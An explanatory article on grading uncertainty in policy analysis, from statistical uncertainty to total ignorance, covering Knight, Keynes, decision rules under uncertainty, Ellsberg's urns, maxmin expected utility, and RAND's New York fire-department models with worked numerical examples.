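# Levels of uncertainty, from statistical uncertainty to total ignorance

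## What it means to grade uncertainty

Grading an uncertainty means stating how much people can still say about something they do not know. A casino knows the odds of every spin of a roulette wheel. A coastal town can describe several possible futures for the nearby sea, but the experts it consults may not agree on any odds for them. Sometimes people know only that they do not understand what is happening, and sometimes they are completely unaware of a danger. Policy analysts, who advise public bodies on the likely consequences of their choices, arrange these conditions on a scale from full knowledge to total ignorance. They use the scale to choose their methods and to tell decision makers how far to trust a result.

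The best-known scale of uncertainty comes from *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003), which defines uncertainty as any departure from complete determinism, an ideal state in which we would know everything precisely. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) instead defines it as the gap between what decision makers know and what they would need to know to choose the best policy. Under either definition, research can increase uncertainty, because people who learn that a process is more complicated than anyone had thought know more but are less certain than before.

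### How a policy analyst uses a model

A policy analysis estimates the consequences of several possible policies and presents them to the people who must choose. Public questions usually involve many alternatives, many affected parties and no single person in charge (Walker, 2000, *Policy analysis*), so the analyst's job is to show the trade-offs and leave the choice to others. Most analysts use a model, which *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the UK's Government Analysis Function, defines as a tool for studying or understanding part of the real world. A model can be a computer program with thousands of equations or a drawing of boxes and arrows.

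The standard framework, which Walker helped to develop, has five parts, each with a letter:

- **X**, the external forces: developments that the decision makers cannot control, such as population growth, prices or new technology.
- **P**, the policies: the actions that the decision makers can take.
- **R**, the system: the part of the world under study and the relationships within it.
- **O**, the outcomes of interest: the results that somebody cares about.
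- **W**, the weights: how much each party cares about each outcome.

External forces (X) and policies (P) act on the system (R) to produce outcomes (O), so O = R(X, P). People judge those outcomes by the weights (W) they give them. If the outcomes fall short of people's goals, the decision makers change P and the analyst runs the model again. Whether something counts as X or P depends on who is deciding. A rule made in Brussels is an external force for a Dutch town but a policy when the European Commission is the client.

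A study from New York illustrates these parts. In the early 1970s Walker belonged to a team from RAND, an American research organisation, that advised the city's fire department on how many crews to send to each alarm (P). The alarms were the external force. The system was the streets, firehouses and crews, and the outcomes included how soon help arrived and how many crews remained for the next call. Using records from 1967 to 1969, the team predicted how often an alarm from each street alarm box in the Bronx would turn out to be a building fire. Walker (2011), in *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, compares two boxes three blocks apart. The predicted share was under half a percent for Box 2277 and almost 32 percent for Box 2209. In 1970 the two boxes had about the same number of alarms, but Box 2277 had no building fires and Box 2209 had 25, of which 12 were serious. The old rule sent the nearest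 three engine companies and two ladder companies to either box, so an alarm at Box 2277 could leave Box 2209 without nearby cover. The study led to a new rule that sent fewer crews to boxes like 2277.

Uncertainty can enter this framework almost anywhere. The analyst may not know which outside developments will matter or how large they will be (X), or which causes produce which effects (R). The parties may disagree about what is valuable, and new parties with different values may appear later (W). Uncertainties about X and R pass through the model and accumulate in the outcomes.

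### Structure, inputs and parameters

The model's structure is the analyst's choice of what to include and how each thing affects the others, for instance whether a fire engine's travel time depends on distance alone or also on the hour of the day. Inputs are data that describe either the current system, such as a map of firehouses, or the outside forces acting on it, such as next year's alarms. Parameters are the constants inside the equations. A few are beyond dispute, like π, and earlier measurement has settled others, like the strength of gravity at a given place. The analyst must choose the rest from experience or calibrate them, which means adjusting them until the model reproduces past observations. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) makes a similar distinction between parametric uncertainty (in the data) and structural uncertainty (in the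 design choices).

Uncertainty can move from one of these places to another. A model with few parameters may describe the world badly, in which case most of the uncertainty is in its structure. Adding parameters may make the model fit past data closely, but the data may be too sparse to estimate each parameter well. Walker and colleagues warn that this extra detail can leave the final result less certain than before.

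### What a probability is

A probability is a number between 0 and 1. When outcomes exclude each other, their probabilities add, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to 1. Each face of a fair die has probability 1/6, so the probability of an even number is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. A probability distribution is the way the total of 1 is divided among the outcomes. These rules of probability do not supply the starting numbers. They also require a complete list of outcomes, since nobody can divide the total among outcomes without knowing what they are.

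People mean different things by a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates a person's degree of confidence from a physical probability that holds whatever anyone thinks, such as the roughly 0.0004 chance that a radium atom decays within a year. In policy analysis, physical probability usually appears as a frequency, the share of cases in which something happens over a long run. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, a page on a website of mathematical explanations, illustrates degree of belief with a coin that has landed but is hidden under a hand. The coin is already heads or tails, so "fifty percent" describes the ignorance of the person looking at the hand, who would accept a bet on heads at even odds.

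Coins also show why analysts ask where an uncertainty comes from. Someone who knows a coin is fair knows the frequency of heads but still cannot predict the next throw, and analysts attribute this to inherent variability. With a bent coin the frequency is unknown too. This additional uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and further throws will reduce it. Walker and colleagues borrow a larger example from the risk analysts Morgan and Henrion. A hospital statistician could compile a precise distribution of the weights of all babies born in Washington, D.C. in 2000, but someone writing before 2020 could be quite unsure about the distribution for 2020.

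A degree of belief needs no record behind it, so a person can put a number on anything. The grade therefore depends on whether probabilities describe the uncertainty adequately, which people dispute, and not just on whether someone has supplied a number. *Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia article by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, reports that the RAND analyst Edward Quade grouped belief-based probabilities with frequencies and called both "among the least of our worries" beside doubts about the state of the world and human behaviour. On climate change, according to Marchau and colleagues, many researchers hold that future emissions are too uncertain to support reliable odds, while their opponents answer that if experts give no odds, people who know less will invent their own. That is a good reason for experts to do the guessing, but their guesses are still less firm than probabilities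 based on a record of past events.

### Four grades in one journey

Suppose a traveller must decide when to leave home for a morning flight, and means to allow an hour for the drive.

- **The odds are known** (statistical uncertainty). She has logged 200 drives to the airport at this time of day, and 190 took an hour or less, so she puts the chance of that at 95 percent.
- **She can list the futures but has no odds** (scenario uncertainty). Railway workers will either settle with their employer overnight or strike in the morning and push train passengers onto the road, and she has no basis for saying which is likelier.
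- **She admits ignorance** (recognized ignorance). The airport is opening a new security hall that day, with a layout and machines that nobody has tried on a crowd, and she knows that she cannot give even a range for the wait.
- **Nobody has thought of it** (total ignorance). A burst water main has flooded the airport car park.

Only someone telling the story afterwards can write that last line. If the traveller had thought of water mains the night before, she could have put them on her list and perhaps even found out how often they burst.

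She therefore has firm knowledge of the ordinary traffic and none of the security hall, though both belong to the system (R). The strike is an external force (X). She and her husband, who is flying with her, may also disagree about the weights, since he would rather risk missing the plane than get up at four. Uncertainty is called deep when analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes, so a disagreement over weights is enough.

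A single quantity can involve more than one grade of uncertainty, as Walker and colleagues point out for model inputs. A traveler driving to the airport can use frequencies to describe the usual variation in the length of her drive, but she has none for a strike that also affects it. Grades can change with time. If the union announces a settlement at midnight, she no longer has to consider the strike. Deeper uncertainty isn't necessarily more important, since she may know nothing about the new café beside her gate without it affecting her trip.

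### Why the grade matters

The traveller's 95 percent is correct for ordinary days. Let s be the probability of a strike, and suppose that on strike days only half of all drives take an hour or less. Her chance of making the drive in time is then

0.95 × (1 − s) + 0.50 × s = 0.95 − 0.45s.

If s is 0, her chance of catching the plane is 95 percent, and if s is 1, it is 50 percent. Without odds for the strike, she can honestly report only that the chance lies between the two. If she reports 95 percent anyway, she has set s to zero, probably without noticing. Logging another thousand drives would make the 95 percent more precise but wouldn't help her estimate s. The formula also leaves out the queue in the new hall and the flooded car park, either of which could make her miss the plane.

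A method that suits one grade of uncertainty can give false confidence at a deeper one. Walker and colleagues write that an analyst who reports only statistical uncertainty takes for granted that the equations describe the world reasonably well and that the calibration data represent the conditions in which people will apply the model. Fauriat (2026) points out in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that whatever the analyst leaves out of the specification does not widen the error bars. He retells a philosophers' story about a turkey that, without making any statistical mistake, grows more confident with each morning's feeding and is most confident just before it is killed for the holiday.

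Forecasts for the Channel Tunnel, the undersea railway between England and France, also failed. Most of the studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry operators, and they greatly overestimated the tunnel's revenue, with devastating consequences for the project. Marchau and colleagues report that twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still did not carry the predicted number of passengers. More careful work on the variables already in the model would not have helped, since no survey of ferry passengers would have added budget airlines to it. This example was chosen because the forecasts failed, so it is not evidence of how often forecasts fail.

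Walker makes the same diagnosis of the 2008 financial crisis, though the evidence is less direct. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, told Congress that he had found "a flaw in the model" by which he understood the world, after forty years of evidence that it worked exceptionally well. Walker interprets this as Greenspan relying only on the past, using methods for known odds in a situation that called for admitting ignorance. The passage Walker quotes is about a picture of how the world works and does not mention probabilities, so the diagnosis is Walker's own, though it fits the turkey example rather well.

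The habit is widespread. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, collected about 370 candidate publications and found that probabilistic methods still predominate. They warn that confusion over what uncertainty means leads analysts to pick unsuitable methods and to underestimate how much they do not know. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) similarly argues that conventional methods often require assumptions that the evidence may not support. It proposes that analysts report the whole range of results that remain plausible, as the traveller should report 50 to 95 percent. Decision makers may also come to distrust the advice. Robert Lempert of RAND argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that methods built on prediction can undermine trust when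 the uncertainty is deep.

Analysts can also treat uncertainty as deeper than it is. If the New York team had treated every alarm box as unpredictable, the fire department would have kept sending five companies to Box 2277. According to Marchau and colleagues, the special methods for deep uncertainty are worth using when the uncertainty is deep, the possible policies are many and the system is complex; otherwise they add little to an ordinary forecast. A wide spread of results also tempts politicians to say that they know too little to act, which Walker considers probably the worst outcome when much is at stake.

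The level of uncertainty also affects how to plan. Walker and colleagues cite the strategist James Schlesinger, who compared Captain Cook's voyage round the globe with Lewis and Clark's journey through the unexplored American West. According to Schlesinger, Cook could set his course years ahead. Lewis and Clark knew they would come to forks but not where or when, so they needed a plan they could change on the way.

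### Names and numbers

Many papers number the grades, but the same number can mean different things in different papers. In the book by Marchau and colleagues, "Level 2" means that probabilities are available. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (2025), a review about software-controlled machines, uses "Level 2" to mean that people lack knowledge and do not realize it. Walker's own publications from 2011 and 2013 define Level 3 differently. The names statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty, recognized ignorance and total ignorance are longer, but a reader can tell from them roughly how much the analyst claims to know.

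## Risk, uncertainty and rules for choosing without odds, 1921 to 1989

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished situations with known odds from those without odds while trying to explain why some firms make a profit, even though perfect competition should push prices down to costs. Knight (1921) argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that people use the word "risk" for two different things. He kept "risk" for measurable uncertainty and called the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty".

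Suppose a company owns a thousand warehouses and knows from long records that about five burn down each year. It can insure them, which turns the fires into a regular expense. Its competitors have the same expense, so nobody profits from bearing it. A manufacturer considering whether to double the size of a factory has no large set of similar decisions from which to calculate the odds. Knight thought that profit and loss come from choices like this.

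Knight sorted probabilities by the grounds people have for them. They can calculate the chance of a six from the shape of a die (a priori probability), or count fires among buildings that are roughly alike (statistical probability). For the factory they have only an estimate, because the case is too unusual to group with others. Knight saw all gradations between statistical probabilities and estimates, since nothing is completely unique. He also noticed that a businessman makes an estimate and then judges how good it is. This second judgement looks like a probability, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat it as an objective one. Elsewhere he offers "subjective probability" as another name for uncertainty, and the risk analyst Roger Cooke is among those who still argue about what he meant.

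Knight did not think the distinction mattered to somebody facing a single choice. He imagined a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls, but not how many of each. If the man has to bet, Knight wrote, he must act as though the chances were equal. Knight also mentioned events so revolutionary that nobody expects them and that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. He did not develop the idea, but it is close to what analysts now call total ignorance.

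### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

The British economist John Maynard Keynes treated probability as part of logic. For him, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, and often that support has no numerical value. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he discusses an English lawsuit by a woman who had been one of 50 contestants for 12 prizes and had wrongly lost her chance to compete. The court could value that chance at 12/50, or 24 percent, of an average prize only by ignoring that she had been head of her district. This made her more likely to win than contestants who had not led theirs, but nobody could say how much more likely.

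Keynes thought that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, a walker may have no rational way to decide whether rain is more likely than not, and can reasonably decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. He also objected to calling such probabilities "unknown". A railway passenger who looks up the accident statistics gains new evidence and so has a new probability, rather than discovering the one he had before.

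By 1937 Keynes was applying this to investment. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. He wrote of the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, "We simply do not know." Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, adds that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had multiplied every advantage by its proper probability.

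### A table without odds

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa set out the standard version of the distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Games and Decisions* (1957). According to *This Week's Citation Classic*, a later note by one of the two, the book was the basic primer in its subject for at least two decades. It distinguishes three conditions for making a choice. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, an action has several possible outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the chooser can list the outcomes, but their probabilities are unknown or have no meaning. Risk in this sense corresponds to statistical uncertainty, and uncertainty to scenario uncertainty.

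In their chapter *Individual decision making under uncertainty* (reprinted 2012), Luce and Raiffa describe the problem as a choice among acts whose value depends on which "state of nature" prevails. The table below shows an example in which a coastal town has three policies and faces four possible futures for the sea. The figures are invented and give the net benefit to the town in millions of euros.

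| Policy | Sea barely rises | Rises slowly | Rises fast | Rises very fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Low dike | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Sea wall | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If one policy did at least as well as another in every future and better in some, the town could drop the weaker one without knowing the odds. Here each policy is best in some future, so the town needs a rule for choosing.

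Under maximin, the town compares the worst result of each policy and picks the policy with the best one. The worst results are 0, 1 and 4, so the town builds the wall. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that the statistician Abraham Wald adapted the rule from the theory of games by treating nature as an opponent. The trouble is that only the worst case counts. Even if the dike were worth 800, 700 and 600 in the first three futures, the town would still build the wall.

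Minimax regret, which the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what the town gets and what it could have got had it known the future. If the sea barely rises, the dike brings 8 and waiting brings 12, so the dike's regret is 4. The largest regret is 5 for waiting, 4 for the dike and 8 for the wall, so the town builds the dike. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the rule to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards, and note that RAND analysts often used it. RAND later applied it across thousands of model runs.

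A defect of the regret rule is that adding an option the town rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose a developer offers to build a beach hotel worth 14 if the sea barely rises and nothing otherwise. The town rejects the hotel because its largest regret is 7. But the offer raises the best available result in the first column from 12 to 14, which raises the dike's largest regret to 6, while that of waiting stays at 5. The town now waits instead of building the dike. Sinn (1980), who defends the rule of equal probabilities, is unconvinced that the score of one option should depend on the others available.

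The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in 1951, in one of a series of short notes that *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) discusses. The town picks a coefficient of optimism α between 0 and 1 and scores each policy as

α × (best result) + (1 − α) × (worst result).

With α at one half, waiting scores 6, the dike 4.5 and the wall 4, so the town waits. The wall scores highest when α is below one third, and waiting does when α is above it. The dike never scores highest, although it is the best policy in two of the four futures, because the score uses only each policy's best and worst results.

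That leaves equal probabilities, also called the principle of insufficient reason. Having no reason to think one future more likely than another, the town averages each row, gets 4.75, 5.5 and 4, and builds the dike. But the answer depends on how someone divided the futures into columns. If the town's engineers split the first future into "falls slightly" and "barely rises", with the same figures under both, the averages become 6.2 for waiting and 6 for the dike, and the town waits, even though nothing about the sea has changed. Knight had another objection. He wrote that with a coin, people know positively that there is no reason for it to favour heads, which is more than knowing of no reason. The town only knows of no reason why one future should be more likely than another.

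| Policy | Worst result | Largest regret | Hurwicz, α = ½ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | **6** | 4.75 |
| Low dike | 1 | **4** | 4.5 | **5.5** |
| Sea wall | **4** | 8 | 4 | 4 |

All four rules need a finished table. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that anyone who starts from one is assumed to have thought of every action worth considering and every contingency that matters. If the town cannot describe the futures or fill in the figures, it is in a state of ignorance and cannot use the rules.

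### The argument that the odds are always there

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the young Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey took a different approach. He began by examining Keynes's theory, then worked out a logic of partial belief. He measured a belief by how far a person will act on it. Someone who will stake €1 to win €2 on an event, but will accept no worse odds, believes to degree 1/3 that it will happen, because at that probability the bet breaks even.

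The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti asked what happens when such beliefs break the rules of probability. If a man will pay €6 for a ticket that pays €10 if the sea rises fast, and €6 for a ticket that pays €10 if it does not, he will spend €12 on the pair and get back exactly €10. De Finetti called beliefs coherent if nobody can use them to sell their holder a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Coherent beliefs follow the rules of probability.

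Savage completed the argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with postulates about choices and proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as if maximizing expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number for how good it is, multiplying that number by the outcome's probability and adding up the results. Ellsberg lists the main postulates in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). The chooser can rank all the options consistently. The choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. If two options pay the same when some event happens, the amount they pay in that event does not affect the choice between them. Savage called this last postulate the sure-thing principle.

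The town example shows why this matters. Suppose the national government promises €5 million in relief if the sea rises very fast, whatever the town has built. The last column becomes 5, 6 and 9. The relief adds the same amount to every policy, so it gives no reason to change their ranking, and it would not change the ranking under any odds. But the dike's worst result is now 6 and the wall's is still 4, so a town that follows maximin switches from the wall to the dike. No single set of odds would justify both choices. In *Games Against Nature*, a RAND study, Milnor (1951) compared the rules by general conditions of this kind.

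Those who side with Savage hold that the town has odds whether or not anybody has written them down. If the other three futures are equally likely, the wall is the best policy only when the chance of a very fast rise is above one half. By building the wall, the town acts as if it believed the chance was that high, and on this view it would do better to ask whether it believes this. If every coherent chooser acts on some set of odds, Knight's distinction no longer matters to choice.

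### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, looked for choices that no odds could explain. He asked people to imagine two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn I has an unknown mix, and Urn II has exactly 50 of each colour. A person bets on a colour and wins $100 by drawing it. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but for both colours they would rather bet on Urn II than Urn I. If those choices reveal probabilities, red and black in Urn I must each have a probability below one half, which is impossible because the two probabilities must sum to 1.

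His other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The table gives the expected value in dollars of four bets, first if black and yellow are equally common and then for the worst possible mix.

| Bet | Red (30) | Black | Yellow | Equal mix | Worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
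| D | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 67 |

People commonly prefer a bet on red (A) to a bet on black (B), but a bet on black or yellow (D) to a bet on red or yellow (C). The first preference implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies the opposite, since yellow wins in both C and D. The two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow pays, so this combination violates the sure-thing principle. The four classic rules do not explain it either. The bets within each pair have the same best and worst payoffs, the same largest regret and the same average, so anyone following those rules would be indifferent between them.

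Ellsberg collected the answers informally, under what he calls "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he reports that a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman strongly supported the result for the two urns. People's responses after he showed them the contradiction are better evidence. Some sided with the postulates, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson. Others thought it over and kept their choices, as Savage himself did when Ellsberg last tested him. The answers also contradict Knight, who had expected the man with the unknown urn to bet as if the chances were equal.

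Ellsberg's explanation is that people consider how good their information is as well as which way it points. He called poor information ambiguous, whether it is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. He proposed a score for each bet:

ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value on any reasonable estimate),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the best estimate. With ρ at one quarter, the bets score about 33, 8, 42 and 67, which matches the common answers. If the person draws a sample from the urn and ρ rises to three quarters, B and C go up to 25 and 58, and the preferences weaken.

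Ellsberg recognized that a defender of Savage would complain that this counts the bad cases twice, since the best estimate already includes them. A practical reply to the two urns is that anyone free to choose the colour can toss a fair coin for it, which gives an even chance of winning from Urn I whatever the mix. Ellsberg's subjects did not have that freedom, and towns seldom do. He also admitted that his rule favours the status quo. People usually think they know the risks of carrying on as before, sometimes only because they have overlooked a danger, while the risks of a new policy are plainly ambiguous. The rule therefore favours the old policy even when that policy is quite dangerous.

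### Choosing with a set of probabilities

The Israeli economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later gave such preferences postulates of their own, as Savage had done for expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which circulated in 1986 and appeared in a journal in 1989, replace the single probability distribution with a set of them, C. The value of an option f is

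V(f) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) × u(f(s)).

Here s is a possible state of the world, P(s) is its probability under one distribution P, and u(f(s)) is how good the result of option f is in that state. For each option, the chooser finds the lowest expected value under any distribution in C, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. For the urn with 30 red balls, C contains every mix of black and yellow. The lowest values, in the last column of the table, are 33, 0, 33 and 67, so option A beats option B and option D beats option C. Ellsberg's score gives the same figures when ρ is zero.

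Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people choose in this way exactly when their preferences meet five conditions. Most are familiar, such as consistent ranking. The usual independence condition says that mixing two options with the same third option does not change their order. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken it to apply only when the third option has the same result in every state. They also add a condition called uncertainty aversion, which says that somebody who likes two options equally must like a random mixture of them at least as much. The coin toss over Urn I is such a mixture, and it turns two bets with unknown odds into one with known odds.

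The rule reduces to ordinary expected utility when C contains one distribution, and to maximin when C contains every possible distribution. Suppose the town's engineers put the chance of a very fast rise between 10 and 40 percent and treat the other three futures as equally likely. The lowest expected values, at 40 percent, are 3.8 for waiting, 4.6 for the dike and 4 for the wall, so the town builds the dike. If the engineers widen the range to between 10 and 60 percent, the dike's lowest expected value falls to 3.4 and the town builds the wall.

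The result for the narrow range is firmer than the result for the wide range. In the narrow range the dike is better than both other policies under every distribution in the set, which *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls an objectively rational choice. In the wide range the dike is better than the wall under some distributions and worse under others. The town chooses the wall only because it judges each policy by its worst distribution, which the same paper calls subjectively rational. A less cautious town with the same engineering report could reasonably choose the dike. Sets of distributions are still uncommon in risk management, and Kutej and Rass left imprecise probability, the family of methods that includes them, outside the main classification in their review of commonly applied methods.

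### The world or the chooser

This leaves open whether a missing probability is a gap in someone's knowledge or a feature of the situation. In Ellsberg's Urn I, the gap is in the bettor's knowledge, because the urn has a definite mix of balls that someone could count. Keynes's example of a European war had nothing to count. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, interprets him as holding that knowledge is uncertain in general because of the nature of its subject matter, with measurable risk as the special case. Knight also attributed the difficulty mostly to the situation, which is too unlike others to be grouped with them. For Savage, probabilities are personal, so a missing one can only mean that the person has failed to think the choice through.

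Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set C from a person's choices, but those choices do not show why the set is wide. One town may build the wall because its engineers disagree and another because its council is timid, and an observer would see the same choice in both. Nehring (2016) argues more generally that formal inference from behaviour alone cannot establish anything beyond behaviour.

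The difference affects how an analyst should grade the town's uncertainty. If the sea's future has no odds because nothing like it has happened before, every careful analyst should grade it as scenario uncertainty, and another survey of experts will not change that. If the odds are missing only because this town's advisers know too little, a better-informed analyst could correctly grade it as statistical uncertainty, and the town should pay for the research.

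## Forecasts, scenarios and admitted ignorance, 1970 to 2002

Unlike Keynes's investors, the analysts of RAND's fire project in New York had a long record of similar events, and they used it well to decide how many crews to send to an alarm. The city then relied on their models to decide which fire companies to close, a harder question, and people still argue about the result.

### Which crews to send

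Alarms in the city rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the number of crews hardly changed. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, report that some companies went out more than 8,000 times a year. Kolesar had worked on the project. Dispatchers had a card for each of about 14,000 alarm boxes, listing the three nearest engine companies and the two nearest ladder companies. When somebody pulled a street alarm, dispatchers sent as many of those five as were free. Swersey (1971), in *Applications of Systems Analysis to Urban Fire Protection*, explains that the rule worked while alarms were rare, because dispatchers had little reason to worry about a second fire.

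To send fewer crews safely, the department needed the probability that an alarm from a given box was a building fire and not a prank or a burning rubbish bin. A box with only a handful of alarms is a poor guide to its own future. Carter and Rolph (1973), in *Empirical Bayes Methods Applied to Spatial Analysis Problems*, grouped the boxes into similar neighbourhoods and used the neighbours' records to improve each box's estimate. In outline, the method is

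estimate = w × (share at the box) + (1 − w) × (share in the neighbourhood).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for boxes with more alarms. Suppose two of a box's five alarms, or 40 percent, were building fires, and the share for the neighbourhood was 10 percent. If w is 0.2, the estimate for the box is 16 percent.

Carter and Rolph made their estimates from Bronx records for 1967 to 1969, then measured how well a dispatch rule using them would have performed in 1970. Walker illustrated the method with Box 2277, which had no building fires in 1970, and Box 2209, which had many. The predictions for both were close, but Carter and Rolph's measurement is a better test of the method than two chosen examples.

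Sending fewer fire companies to each alarm can bring more of them there sooner. Swersey describes a computer simulation of the Bronx with companies at their real locations and alarms arriving at random. The firefighters' unions wanted more companies, and the managers wanted to send fewer to each alarm. Adding companies reduced the workload less than the team expected, because the extra companies mostly filled out dispatches that had been short of the standard five. When only two engines and one ladder were sent, they arrived faster, but a third engine or second ladder took longer to come. When the team combined the smaller dispatch with a few extra companies at night, every arriving company got there sooner on average, because more companies were free when an alarm came in.

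In November 1972 the department introduced the new rule, called adaptive response, in the areas with the most fires. Walker notes that the rule depends on stationarity, meaning that past patterns continue. This held very well between 1967 and 1970, but the rule would work badly if the patterns changed from year to year. The total number of alarms could double without making the estimates worse, provided that the share of alarms from each box that were building fires stayed about the same. If landlords abandoned the houses around Box 2277, that share could rise, and the department would send too few crews until its records reflected the change.

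### Which companies to close

In the same month the city disbanded six of its roughly 375 fire companies and moved seven others. More closings followed as its finances worsened, and Green and Kolesar count 24 closed company locations by 1978. To compare the possible closings, the team estimated the average distance from a firehouse to a fire as

distance = k × √(A / n),

where A is the area of a district, n is the number of companies free to respond and k is a constant. If a district goes from 16 free companies to 15, the average distance grows by 3 percent. If it goes from four to three, the distance grows by 15 percent. A closing therefore appears to cost least where companies are most densely packed.

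The department had placed more fire companies where fires were common. The team sorted neighbourhoods into seven classes of hazard and compared response times within each class, so a busy district with quick responses could lose a company to bring it closer to the class average. Thomson (2012), writing in a firefighters' trade magazine, points out that the places in New York with short response times are also the places with heavy losses.

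Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, two epidemiologists who obtained RAND's reports in 1973, hold the cuts largely responsible for the fires that destroyed much of the South Bronx. Wallace and Wallace (2017) say in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* that RAND first assumed fire engines travelled at 20 miles an hour, then timed 2,000 responses by only 15 units, 11 of them in Lower Manhattan. Their more serious complaint is that the team judged closings by response time and not by deaths, injuries and damage.

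RAND's analysts knew about this gap. Carter and Ignall's *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (1970) discussed using such internal measures as stand-ins for the losses people care about. In a 1975 article that Thomson quotes, members of the team presumed that faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". Five years after the first closings, RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) compared damage with distance in 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. It estimated that 3 to 7 percent of the fires were already serious when crews were sent out. The city had good statistics on where alarms came from but had not measured the effect of a minute's delay. More alarm records could not remove this uncertainty, because it was in the model's structure.

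In *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models*, published in *Management Science* in 1980, the Wallaces attacked the models and questioned the modellers' professional competence. *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* dismissed this as a repeat of allegations the Wallaces had been making for more than three years. The journalist Joe Flood revived the charge in his book *The Fires* (2010). According to Penguin Random House's summary of the book, *A revealing account of the first time computer modeling met City Hall*, fires displaced more than 600,000 people because the city used RAND's models to withdraw protection from its poorest neighbourhoods.

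Wolfe, in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, defends John O'Hagan, then the fire chief and apparently a relative of hers. She objects that RAND supplied tools and did not make the decisions. She also counts ten companies gained and five lost in the Bronx between 1965 and 1977, but that total includes the companies the city opened in the late 1960s to cope with the rise in fires, so it is little help in judging whether the later closings were wise. She argues more convincingly that the closings did not start the fires. The historian Bench Ansfield, whose work Temple University (2025) describes, argues that landlords set the most destructive ones to collect insurance money. Slower crews could still have let those fires spread. But arson, abandonment and closings hit the same neighbourhoods in the same years, so the rise in fires after 1972 is not enough to determine how much damage the closings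 did.

### Varying the numbers

An analyst who has to assume a number, such as 20 miles an hour, can at least use a sensitivity analysis to find out how much the result depends on it. The analyst runs the model with the best estimate of every input, then changes one input to its lowest and highest plausible values and sees how far the result moves. The analyst then resets that input and does the same with the next one.

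Suppose a district covers nine square miles and has six fire companies, two of them busy. With k at 0.6, the average distance is 0.6 × √(9/4) = 0.9 miles, which takes 2.7 minutes at 20 miles an hour. The table gives the average travel time in minutes for other speeds and other numbers of busy companies.

| Speed | One busy | Two busy | Four busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 20 mph | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
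| 25 mph | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Suppose the department wants to keep the average below four minutes. Lowering only the speed raises the time to 3.6 minutes, and raising only the number of busy companies raises it to 3.8. Both results are below four minutes, but the two changes together give 5.1. An analysis that changes one input at a time misses such combinations and does not show how often they occur.

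Monte Carlo simulation, which physicists developed in the 1940s and named after the casino, gives an answer in terms of odds. It takes five steps:

1. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution.
2. A computer draws one value for each input at random.
3. It runs the model with those values and records the result.
4. It repeats this thousands of times.
5. The analyst counts how often each result came up.

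Suppose the speed is 15, 20 or 25 miles an hour with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent, and one, two or four companies are busy with probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent. If the two inputs are independent, the lowest speed and four busy companies occur together 0.25 × 0.20 = 5 percent of the time. In 10,000 draws, about 500 would exceed four minutes, and the share would rarely differ from 5 percent by more than half a percentage point.

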